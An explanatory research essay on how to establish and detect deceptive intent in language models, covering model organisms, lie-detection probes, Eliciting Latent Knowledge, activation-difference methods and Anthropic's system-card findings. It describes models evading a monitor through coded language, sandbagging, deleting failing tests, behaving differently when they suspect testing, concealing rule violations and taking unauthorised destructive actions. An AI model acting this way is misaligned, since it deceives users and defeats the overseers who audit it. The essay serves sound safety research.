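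A single transcript rarely establishes a model's intent. Smith and colleagues use the example of a whining dog, and suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit.

Their hardest example is a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on the loans. The training data are deliberately biased, so the model earns more reward when applicants of certain nationalities do well, but a monitor penalises any explicit mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which conveys the bias without triggering the monitor. It may be planning to conceal information, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it is a reflex, because the training task was so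 narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question.

They would investigate with counterfactual tests, in which researchers put the model in closely related situations, try to change what it believes, and measure how its actions change. For example, researchers could tell the loan model that nobody will check the summaries. A model that had been hiding nationality from the monitor would then have reason to state it openly, while a model whose wording was a reflex would not change it. But unchanged wording could mislead researchers, because a model that was hiding nationality deliberately would also keep its wording if it disbelieved the announcement.

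Mixing the levels can badly distort a benchmark. Suppose 90 of its 100 deceptive transcripts come from conditioned models and 10 from tactical ones. A detector that catches only the conditioned deception would find 90% of the total, while one that catches only the tactical deception would find 10%, even though the second is the one a developer needs for model B.

### Playing a part, or believing it

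Chatbots rarely deceive people unprompted, so researchers often write a fictional scenario that invites deception. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The system prompt gives the agent a breach to hide and a cover story, and the President then asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been playing a character rather than trying to deceive anyone.

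To check how real such prompts seem to models, Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would be likely to meet each one in deployment. Three of the four rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than system prompts collected from real users. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. These answers suggest that models can recognise the prompts as artificial, but the questions themselves may have prompted the suspicion, and a model that recognises a fiction when asked about it may not have done so while writing its reply.

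In another case, a user asked a multiple-choice biology question, claimed that a correct answer would help him build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, then frequently explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The explanation is evidence against reading the wrong answer as a well-meant lie, since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to tell him so. Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely looking for a compromise between refusing and following the format instruction.

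A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false statement may be sincere. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. By contrast, after the MASK scenarios, simply inviting the model to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its own identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so a benchmark would be wrong to label its claim to be Qwen a lie.

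That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence does not establish it, because a model determined to keep up a lie would also insist that it was Qwen. Ordinarily, an investigator can learn what a model believes by asking it in several ways. When the model may be maintaining a lie, its answers are no longer reliable evidence, and the investigator has to infer the belief from other contexts. Smith and colleagues' experiment shows that the model's belief may differ in those contexts.

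### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find none of them sufficient alone.

Instead of deceptive intent, researchers could look for *known falsehoods*, in which a model states the opposite of what it believes. These are easier to produce, but labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes. If training makes a model answer wrongly after a trigger, the model may know that the answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether fiction counts as falsehood. A detector of known falsehoods now seems unlikely to catch all strategic deception, although Smith and colleagues expected it to. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open-source models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A coding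 model that has deleted a failing test can truthfully report that every remaining test passes.

Another source of labels is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is rarely in doubt. But if researchers take all their deceptive examples from such cases, a detector can score well just by recognising statements of deceptive intent. Researchers then can't tell from the score whether the detector works on a model that leaves its plan out of its written reasoning.

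*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) shows that the method used to label a model's beliefs can favour a detector that uses the same evidence. Cooney built 13 model organisms, verified their hidden beliefs in their chains of thought, and showed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Every detector that used activations or the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on these organisms than on models merely prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Cooney attributes part of the judge's success to the verification, which favoured beliefs that a reader could find in the chain of thought.

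Researchers can also study deception outside staged experiments, for example in coding agents that act through software tools. An agent's actions can contradict its words, and Smith and colleagues regard catching someone in the act as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. They are optimistic about this work, but natural cases have many competing explanations. An agent that alters tests to pass them, for instance, may have picked up a habit that training rewarded. Smith and colleagues also thought it quite possible, writing in 2025, that models of the time showed no strategic deception in such settings.

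Detectors trained on simple deception may generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody can check whether it has happened without labelled examples of strategic deception. A developer would need to know this before delaying a release because a detector raised an alarm.

### What fine-tuning can settle

The remaining workaround is to fine-tune a known belief or motive into a model, which is how auditing games get their correct answers. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this approach for three reasons, but came to think that none of them solved the problem.

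As they had hoped, fine-tuning does produce models that lie more often than ordinary ones. But standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, so the lying may be a conditioned response. They think this is probably true of the password-locked models built at the UK AI Security Institute. Cedar, the sandbagger in the institute's auditing game, was also password-locked. The game's answer key established that Cedar underperformed without its password, but not that it was trying to look weak.

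They had also hoped to plant a belief in a model and then assume the model held it. Researchers usually do the planting by training the model on generated documents in which a claim is true, as Anthropic did for half the AuditBench models. But researchers still have to check that the model believes the claim, using the same checks they would use on any other model. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that the technique sometimes fails to implant the intended belief, especially when the claim is implausible. A belief implanted by fine-tuning can also be present in some contexts and absent in others, as an ordinary belief can.

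Finally, they had hoped to train models to hide their lies more persistently, since many model organisms admit to lying as soon as they are asked. Anthropic had this problem when it tested lie detection on models it had fine-tuned to lie. Asking a model whether its own statement was truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best technique Anthropic found reached only 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so 0.5 is guessing. Anthropic notes that it had trained these models to lie, but not to defend their lies coherently elsewhere.

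Training a model not to confess removes this shortcut, but it also removes evidence that the label is true. If a model denies a belief however anyone asks, researchers need other evidence that it still holds it. Smith and colleagues see promise in beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to conceal the user's gender still adapt their answers to it. Using such beliefs is a good solution where possible, but it limits which beliefs researchers can plant, and the model may still be acting as if it holds a belief that it doesn't.

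The reward-seeking model is a harder case because its label is a motive. Its odd behaviours could mean that it wants high scores from reward models, that it has dozens of unrelated habits, or that it is acting like the reward-seeking AI in its training documents. To test for unrelated habits, an investigator could tell the model about a reward-model bias that was absent from its training. The model should exploit the new bias if it wants high scores, but not if it only has unrelated habits. A model playing the role of a reward-seeker would probably exploit it too, so the investigator would also have to change the setting to one where that role no longer fitted and check whether the behaviour continued.

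A key can therefore be true about intent, but only if its makers have done this sort of work. AuditBench's checks covered only behaviour.

### Solving for belief and desire together

Every test so far for tactical deception, including those involving the sceptical dog owner and the new bias, examines what a system does when its circumstances change. This could be because behaviour is the only evidence researchers know how to interpret, or because an aim is only a pattern in behaviour. Which explanation is right affects whether an internal reading could show that a behavioural label is wrong.

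Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Biologists can often infer what an animal believes because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food, safety or a mate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt. Handing over faulty code would make sense for model B if it wanted to help and believed the code worked, but also if it wanted to cause damage and believed the code was broken.

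Philosophers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s under the name *radical interpretation*. Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) rules out starting with detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out the meanings and the beliefs together. If a stranger shouts a word whenever a lion appears, the word may mean "lion", but only if the stranger believes that a lion is there. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*: roughly, the interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, stress that he considered charity part of what interpretation is, rather than an optional aid.

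In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) allowed the interpreter far more evidence. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of each part of his body, his history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts, the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and wants another, not how anyone could find out.

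His answer was that a correct interpretation is one that fits the common-sense principles connecting attitudes with evidence, speech and action. He listed six, of which three bear most directly on models like A and B:

- *Charity.* Karl should believe and want what we would in his place, allowing for his evidence and training.
- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's preferred version, each action has the highest expected utility of those open to him.
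- *Manifestation.* Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has "some special reason for deception or secrecy".

The manifestation principle lets an auditor take model B's statements at face value only if B has no reason to deceive, and the audit is meant to find out whether it does. Lewis's preferred procedure starts with all of Karl's behaviour and his life history, uses them to settle his beliefs and desires, and only then works out what his words mean. If A and B have given the same answers, the principle of charity favours the interpretation on which both want to help, so an auditor who relied on it too early would clear B. Lewis's ideal interpreter would avoid this mistake by knowing all the physical facts, including what B would do when no evaluator is watching.

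Lewis assumed that two people who were physically identical, including in their histories, must have the same beliefs and desires. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treats Lewis's project as a relative of interpretability, with weights and activations taking the place of Karl's physical states, and contrasts it with Davidson's restriction to behaviour. The two differ less than this suggests, because although Lewis's interpreter knows what is inside Karl's head, none of Lewis's six principles mentions it. They refer to behaviour, dispositions to speak, and the evidence and training that Karl has received. Lewis allowed that he might have overlooked some principles, and anyone who wants activations to settle questions of intent would have to supply a principle that refers to them.

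### If an aim is a pattern in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) described the *intentional stance*, a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then expects it to act accordingly. Dennett held that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires, and that having a particular belief just means that the best interpretation of the system as a rational agent includes that belief.

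Some critics objected that this makes belief a matter of opinion. Dennett replied that whether the stance succeeds does not depend on who adopts it. He imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They can predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, without treating him as an agent. But unless they notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they miss a real pattern in the world. Dennett denied that a lectern wants to stay where it is, because describing it that way predicts nothing that people did not already know.

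This account suits safety work because it connects an aim to what a model would do, which is the source of the danger. It also applies to systems built unlike a brain. And it gives an answer key a clear meaning, because "this model wants to be released" becomes a claim about what the model would do in many possible situations, some of which researchers can stage. Smith and colleagues adopt this account, so for them counterfactual tests examine the facts that make a label true.

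On this view, a reading of a model's internals is wrong if it conflicts with the complete facts about the model's behaviour. Suppose an auditor reads B's internals as showing a plan for sabotage, but B would not commit or assist sabotage on any possible input, and the plan would not help to predict anything else B does. The reading is then wrong. But an auditor only ever has transcripts, not the complete facts, and an internal reading can rightly overturn a conclusion drawn from transcripts if it predicts how B behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. An intent oracle would be a procedure that finds the beliefs and desires that best predict everything a model would do. Neither the weights nor a list of every possible output would be enough, since the Martians have the equivalent of both.

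The standard objection to Dennett's definition is a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, which stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation and looks each one up. It could behave exactly like a strategic deceiver without planning anything. Smith and colleagues note that no classifier could learn to spot this machine's lies from the way it stores its replies. They add that storing every reply GPT-3 could give would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly argues that behaviour limits internal design. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate a water tank, but once engineers give it several ways of sensing the cold and many ways of responding, its insides have to become complex and it suits fewer other jobs. So the lookup table is a serious objection to Dennett's definition, but a poor guide to any model that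 a company could build.

Chess programs illustrate a more realistic difficulty. A program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, because its search finds good moves one at a time. An opponent can rely on this pattern even though the program need not represent discovered attacks at all. If a language model's deception were a pattern of this kind, it would be real on Dennett's account, but a probe might have nothing consistent to detect.

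### If an aim is an inner state

The rival view is that a belief or desire is a particular state inside a system, with its own causes and effects. Dennett described it to argue against its stronger forms. On this view, whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is as much a fact about their internal state as whether they have a virus. With a sufficiently advanced science of the brain, researchers could find the belief even in a person determined to hide it, and could overrule any method that relied on behaviour. Auditors of model B hope to do the same with the model's intent.

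There is a good case for treating a model's intent as an inner state rather than a pattern in its behaviour. A plan and a reflex seem to be different things even when they lead to the same act, and the difference explains why they lead to different acts in new situations. A model might want to sabotage its developer but, on every input it could ever receive, be more afraid of being caught. It would then always behave well. If an aim is only a pattern in behaviour, there is little basis for ascribing the desire to this model, yet the desire may be there as an inner state, held in check by the fear. A developer would have reason to care, because further training could weaken the fear and leave the desire.

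An auditor looking for such a desire needs a theory of which states count as which attitudes. Chalmers surveys the philosophical candidates and concludes that nothing close to a complete theory exists. Most of the candidates rely on a mix of two kinds of principle. Under *information* principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, as a neuron represents edges if it fires when edges are present. Under *use* principles, what a state represents depends on its later effects in the system. Probes rely mainly on information, and interventions such as patching and steering rely on use. Chalmers notes that information works less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open.

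Desires are especially difficult to label. The classic use principle says, roughly, that a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This again defines a state by action, so applying the principle to a model's internals still requires knowing what the state makes the model do. Probes do not avoid this problem. Chalmers observes that they apply to belief-like states and do not obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are. A collection of models with correctly labelled goals would provide that information, but Smith and colleagues say such a collection is missing.

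In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of probing a model's beliefs and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs. A probe trained on true and false sentences about geography might track what the model believes, what most people say, or what sounds like an encyclopedia, because these rarely differ in the training examples. In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and treat the question as largely empirical.

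If aims are inner states, an oracle would look like the *thought logging* system Chalmers describes, which would use the computational facts about an AI to list its attitudes as they change. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. These entries would separate goals from beliefs, which a list of active concepts does not. Even a feature researchers have labelled "sycophancy" may not reveal a goal, because a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

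Chalmers thinks thought logging should be possible in principle, given a complete theory and full knowledge of the model's computation, and subject to limits on what anyone can compute. It might also require facts about the model's surroundings, because on many theories what a state is about depends partly on what it is connected to. Lewis later qualified his own account in a related way, writing in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as though Karl were a unique being and not a member of a kind. If what matters is how a state normally works in beings of the same kind, auditors would also have to decide what kind a fine-tuned model belongs to.

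The behavioural account is the better guide for deciding whether to release a model in its current form. Researchers can test its labels, and it leaves out only differences that would never show in anything the model does. The inner-state account becomes more important if the developer plans to keep training the model. But its supporters currently have no accepted way to show that a state is a desire except by examining what it leads the model to do, so they need the same experiments as the behavioural account.

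### Models with no determinate aim

An answer key with a space for the model's aim assumes there is a single aim to record. Smith and colleagues doubt that interpretation always yields a unique answer. Someone who has left a keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, and there may be no deeper truth about which of these describes the belief. Such vagueness is harmless in an audit, since auditors don't need to know whether model B wants release "soon" or "this month".

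Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles, and that different compromises between them give different answers, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit *perfectly*. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the principles. Dennett more readily accepted that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, although it is an objective fact that the case is unclear. Both expected such problems to be limited in human beings. Lewis claimed only that interpretation should nearly always have a solution within the range of human possibility, and a language model lies outside that range.

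Language models also seem more likely than people to produce unclear cases, because what they appear to believe and want depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose auditors record a model's verdicts on 1,000 new bills. The hypothesis that it opposes regulation predicts 71% of them, the hypothesis that it copies the user's politics predicts 70%, and no other hypothesis does better. The auditors should then try bills on which the two hypotheses disagree. If each hypothesis predicts about half of those verdicts, with no pattern that anyone can find, further study may not reveal a hidden preference. On the behavioural account, there may be none. On the inner-state account, the model might contain a definite desire that other processes keep disrupting, or several states that each perform part of a desire's function.

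If a model has no determinate aim, an intent oracle would have to be able to report that, and a game that awards points only for naming an aim would score the correct report as a failure. Christiano's definition of alignment, which depends on what the system is trying to do, may not settle whether such a model is aligned. The model could still be dangerous. If it writes sabotaged code in some contexts, that code does the same damage whether or not the model has a stable aim.

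## From planted behaviours to goals nobody planted

A developer who audits a new model has to trust a method whose accuracy researchers could measure only on models with planted flaws. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu from the Alignment Research Center, describes a general form of this problem. The report concerns a model's knowledge of the world rather than its goals. As EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains, nobody has a sure way to recover knowledge that a model has and people don't.

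### The diamond in the vault

In the main example of LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a sequence of actions, such as locking a door, and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera, so the video would look good whatever happened in the room. A thief could also take the diamond and replace the camera feed with a recording of it on its pedestal. A predictor that models the vault well would represent the theft and the replaced feed, but a person watching the video would notice neither.

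To get at this information, the developer trains a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training examples come from cases in which people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these examples. A *translator* reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a *simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

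| What happens | What the video shows | People's label | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the developer has 10,000 examples, all from the first two rows, both reporters answer every one correctly, so the training data cannot determine which of them the developer gets. If 20 of those examples are mislabelled because they are thefts that nobody noticed, the translator will disagree with the labels on 0.2% of the examples and the simulator on none, so training will favour the simulator.

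The same problem arises with questions about aims. An activation oracle is a reporter trained on answers that come from texts people can read. A developer could instead train one on model organisms with labelled aims. It might learn to find the state that drives a model's behaviour, or it might learn to give the conclusion a well-informed person would draw from that behaviour. Both kinds of oracle would give the same answers about organisms whose behaviour reveals their aims, but only the first would report a hidden aim in model B.

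### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu judged each proposed remedy by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail. A remedy that fails this demanding standard might still work on the models that companies build.

The most direct remedy is to get better labels. People could add sensors, run experiments or use other AI systems to understand difficult cases. This would let them detect more thefts and train the reporter on them. But if the predictor contains information that even a well-assisted person could not discover, the training data still fit a simulator, which would now imitate the better-informed person.

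A developer could also penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than imitating a human. That may be true if the predictor represents diamonds much as people do. But as predictors become more advanced, their concepts may move further from human ones and become harder to translate, while a person remains about as hard to imitate. A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. It favours the translator if the translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, but not if putting them into human terms takes more computation than imitating a person.

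Another idea is to require consistent answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues developed a version of it for language models in 2022. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* explains the motivation with the example of an AI that insists, in Danish, that it speaks no Danish: what a model says and what it knows can come apart. The method therefore trains a probe without asking the model anything and without any labels. It takes a statement x⁺, such as "The diamond is in the vault", and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe p that makes this quantity small:

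[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises a probe whose probabilities for the two statements do not add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by giving every statement 0.5.

For the faked video, a probe that tracks the predictor's knowledge might give x⁺ a probability of 0.05 and x⁻ a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.0025. A probe that tracks what a viewer would believe might give 0.95 and 0.05, for the same loss. Requiring consistency rules out incoherent probes, but people's beliefs about whether a diamond is in a vault are coherent too. Probing for consistency was one of the two methods that Levinstein and Herrmann found to generalise badly.

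Experiments with labelled probes have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes often recovered the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one, though they did worse on questions harder than those in their training data. A probe can therefore generalise beyond its labelled examples, but the researchers could score the hard questions only because they knew the answers, and they had planted the models' errors themselves.

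Christiano later proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which avoids translation. The developer collects cases in which everything is known to be fine and studies what inside the model normally leads it to predict a picture of a diamond. In a new case, a detector checks whether the model reached the same prediction in the usual way. If the video is faked, the model reaches the prediction differently, and the detector raises an alarm even if nobody can say what the difference means.

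The approach depends on the trusted cases really being fine. For model B, the trusted cases would probably be evaluations, so the detector would treat it as normal for B to help because it expects a test. The detector might still raise an alarm in deployment, when B first answers without expecting a test. But it could also raise one for model A, because real users ask for things that evaluators never thought of.

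### Narrow training leaves a readable trace

Model organisms might also be easier to read than ordinary models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a single topic shifts its activations even when it is processing text about something else. Their method, the *activation difference lens*, has four steps:

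1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. Record the activations of each model's middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. At each token position j, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the samples: δ̄ⱼ = mean(hⱼ fine-tuned − hⱼ original).
3. Convert each average into words. One way is the logit lens. Another, *Patchscope*, inserts a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens, and records which token the model produces.
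4. Add a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests, using the largest scale at which the text stays coherent.

Averaging removes the differences that depend on the text. If the differences on three samples were (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), their average would be (2, 0), the part all three share.

The results can be surprisingly explicit. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered this model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice, given the same request, suggested that the user triple the risk.

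The study covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from generated documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the type of organism and the model it was built from.

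Minder and colleagues then asked agents based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. Some agents received the output of the lens, while others received only the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Agents could also send a limited number of further prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A grader with the correct description scored each conclusion from 1 to 5.

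| Evidence | Further prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation difference lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens and five prompts, the agent more than doubled the success rate of an agent with 50 prompts and no lens. The paper also reports that the lens made agents over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which is the ratio of 30% to 1%. A baseline so close to zero makes that ratio unstable, so the gap of 29 percentage points describes the result better. A grade of 2 is also a modest achievement, since an agent auditing a model that had learned false facts about baking could earn it by identifying baking as the topic, without noticing that anything was false.

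Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

Here P picks out the component along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. In all three models tested, the replacement worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents. In two of the three, it improved predictions of ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, a small Gemma model, it slightly worsened predictions of ordinary text, but so did comparable replacements along unrelated directions.

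If the trace arises because every fine-tuning document shares a topic, adding documents on other topics should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples greatly weakened the trace, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, steering with the difference produced text almost as unrelated to the fine-tuning topic as the model's normal answers. In one small Llama model, the first 4,000 samples removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Mixing can therefore make an organism less conspicuous but also weaken the property it was meant to have.

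### What the trace undermines

The trace gives reason to doubt that an internal tool that finds a planted behaviour would also find a similar aim that arose in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found that the kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace, while training on a broader professional domain left a partial one. A tool may therefore succeed on a model organism by picking up a signal that a naturally acquired aim would not produce.

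This could also affect tools that learn from model organisms, such as Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter. As in the vault example, the adapter could have learned to translate a model's learned dispositions, or to recognise the topic of its most recent training. Either kind of adapter would score well on more organisms of the same kind.

Such a trace may partly explain why internal tools helped most on AuditBench's document-trained models, since half of the other models' training data was ordinary conversation. But the two studies used different models, tools and training data, so there may be another explanation.

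If anything, the result makes a tool's failures on model organisms more informative. A tool that cannot find a behaviour whose topic is present in the activations on almost any text is unlikely to do better when the signal is weaker. The result also has little effect on the behavioural side of auditing games, because an investigator who gets a model to write sabotaged code has found a real fault whatever the model's activations look like.

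In some audits, the trace is what the auditor needs. If an employee secretly fine-tuned a company's model on a narrow set of sabotage examples, an auditor with both the original and the fine-tuned model might quickly find the topic by comparing them. An earlier version of the model can also work for the comparison. In a test on five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chatbot with the raw language model the chatbot was made from.

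Mixing ordinary text into the training data is good practice when building a model organism, but the behaviour is still planted. Minder and colleagues say they cannot rule out other artefacts of narrow training. Even if the mixing worked perfectly, tests on the organism would show only how well a tool finds what people thought to plant.

### Whether a released model thinks it is in a test

Developers nevertheless use interpretability tools on models that have no planted behaviour to check the findings against. Anthropic describes this work in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes on the testing of each new model. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 listed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, among the subjects of its alignment assessment. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features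 and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to an output.

Researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations associated with evaluation awareness and repeated their automated behavioural tests. Anthropic, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

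Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than in tests, because it would not suspect a test there. Or suspicion might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would be just as useful against a real attacker. Mowshowitz thought it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

One way would be to check whether the representations are active on real requests for harmful help. If they are mostly inactive, the model already behaves in deployment roughly as it did under suppression, and the original tests made it look too safe. If they are active, and suppressing them makes the model more cooperative with those requests, the original tests are a better guide. The experiment would also need a control that suppresses unrelated representations of similar strength, since any large disturbance might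 make a model less careful.

The suppression may also have been incomplete. Mowshowitz notes that it reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test but had less effect on unspoken awareness. If Opus 4.6 still recognised many of the tests, the experiment did not measure how it behaves when it believes a situation is real, and the modest increase might understate the difference.

Suppressing the same kind of representation in the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, seems to have raised deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models, according to AllThings.How, a technology site. The site also reports that Anthropic released the model without fully resolving why. Internal access is valuable for finding results like this. Fewer than 1% of transcripts from the ordinary behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, so an auditor who read only transcripts would have had little reason to suspect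 that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour.

### Readings of concealment and wrongdoing

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. The model's card made more use of readings about motives. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients to find features that affected the model's output. The labels for these features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

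*Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model did something it was not allowed to do, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this, but that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic therefore detected concealment in particular episodes without concluding that the model had a lasting aim to deceive.

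Anthropic had more than one kind of evidence for these readings. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a blog post about the card, describes an episode in which concealment features became active as the model wrote code to clean up after itself, while a separate tool described the same activity as avoiding detection. The post warns that such tools can hallucinate but says the agreement is hard to dismiss.

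Agreement between the two tools is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each tool reports concealment in 80% of the episodes where a model is concealing something and in 10% of those where it is not, one report multiplies the odds of concealment by 8. Two reports multiply them by 64 if the tools' errors are independent, but by little more than 8 if both tools tend to mistake routine tidying for concealment. Some shared errors are likely because both tools read activations from the same model. Running them on many cases in which a model deletes temporary files for innocent reasons would show how often both raise a false alarm.

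Anthropic also steered earlier versions of Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions and personas, and measured how often the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files without authorisation. The blog post reports that relaxed models took more of these actions. This is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but it is little evidence that the concealment features are labelled correctly, because steering with one set of vectors does not test the meaning of another.

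In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic applied internal readings to a similar question. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic said its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. That awareness would rule out an innocent mistake about the rules, but it would not show why the model acted. The model could have acted because it wanted to finish the task, because training had rewarded such shortcuts, or because it was indifferent to the rules. A developer would respond differently to each. Researchers would learn more by changing what the model believed about the rules and seeing whether it still took the same actions.

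All these readings concern episodes in which the model had already done something that looked wrong, so researchers knew where to look and could compare the reading with what the model did. An auditor searching for model B's aim would have neither advantage. Optimising a model against an internal monitor can also make the monitor unreliable.

### From separate readings to an overall verdict

Before it releases a model, Anthropic has to combine such findings into a judgement about risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely in Anthropic's models. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment of those models.

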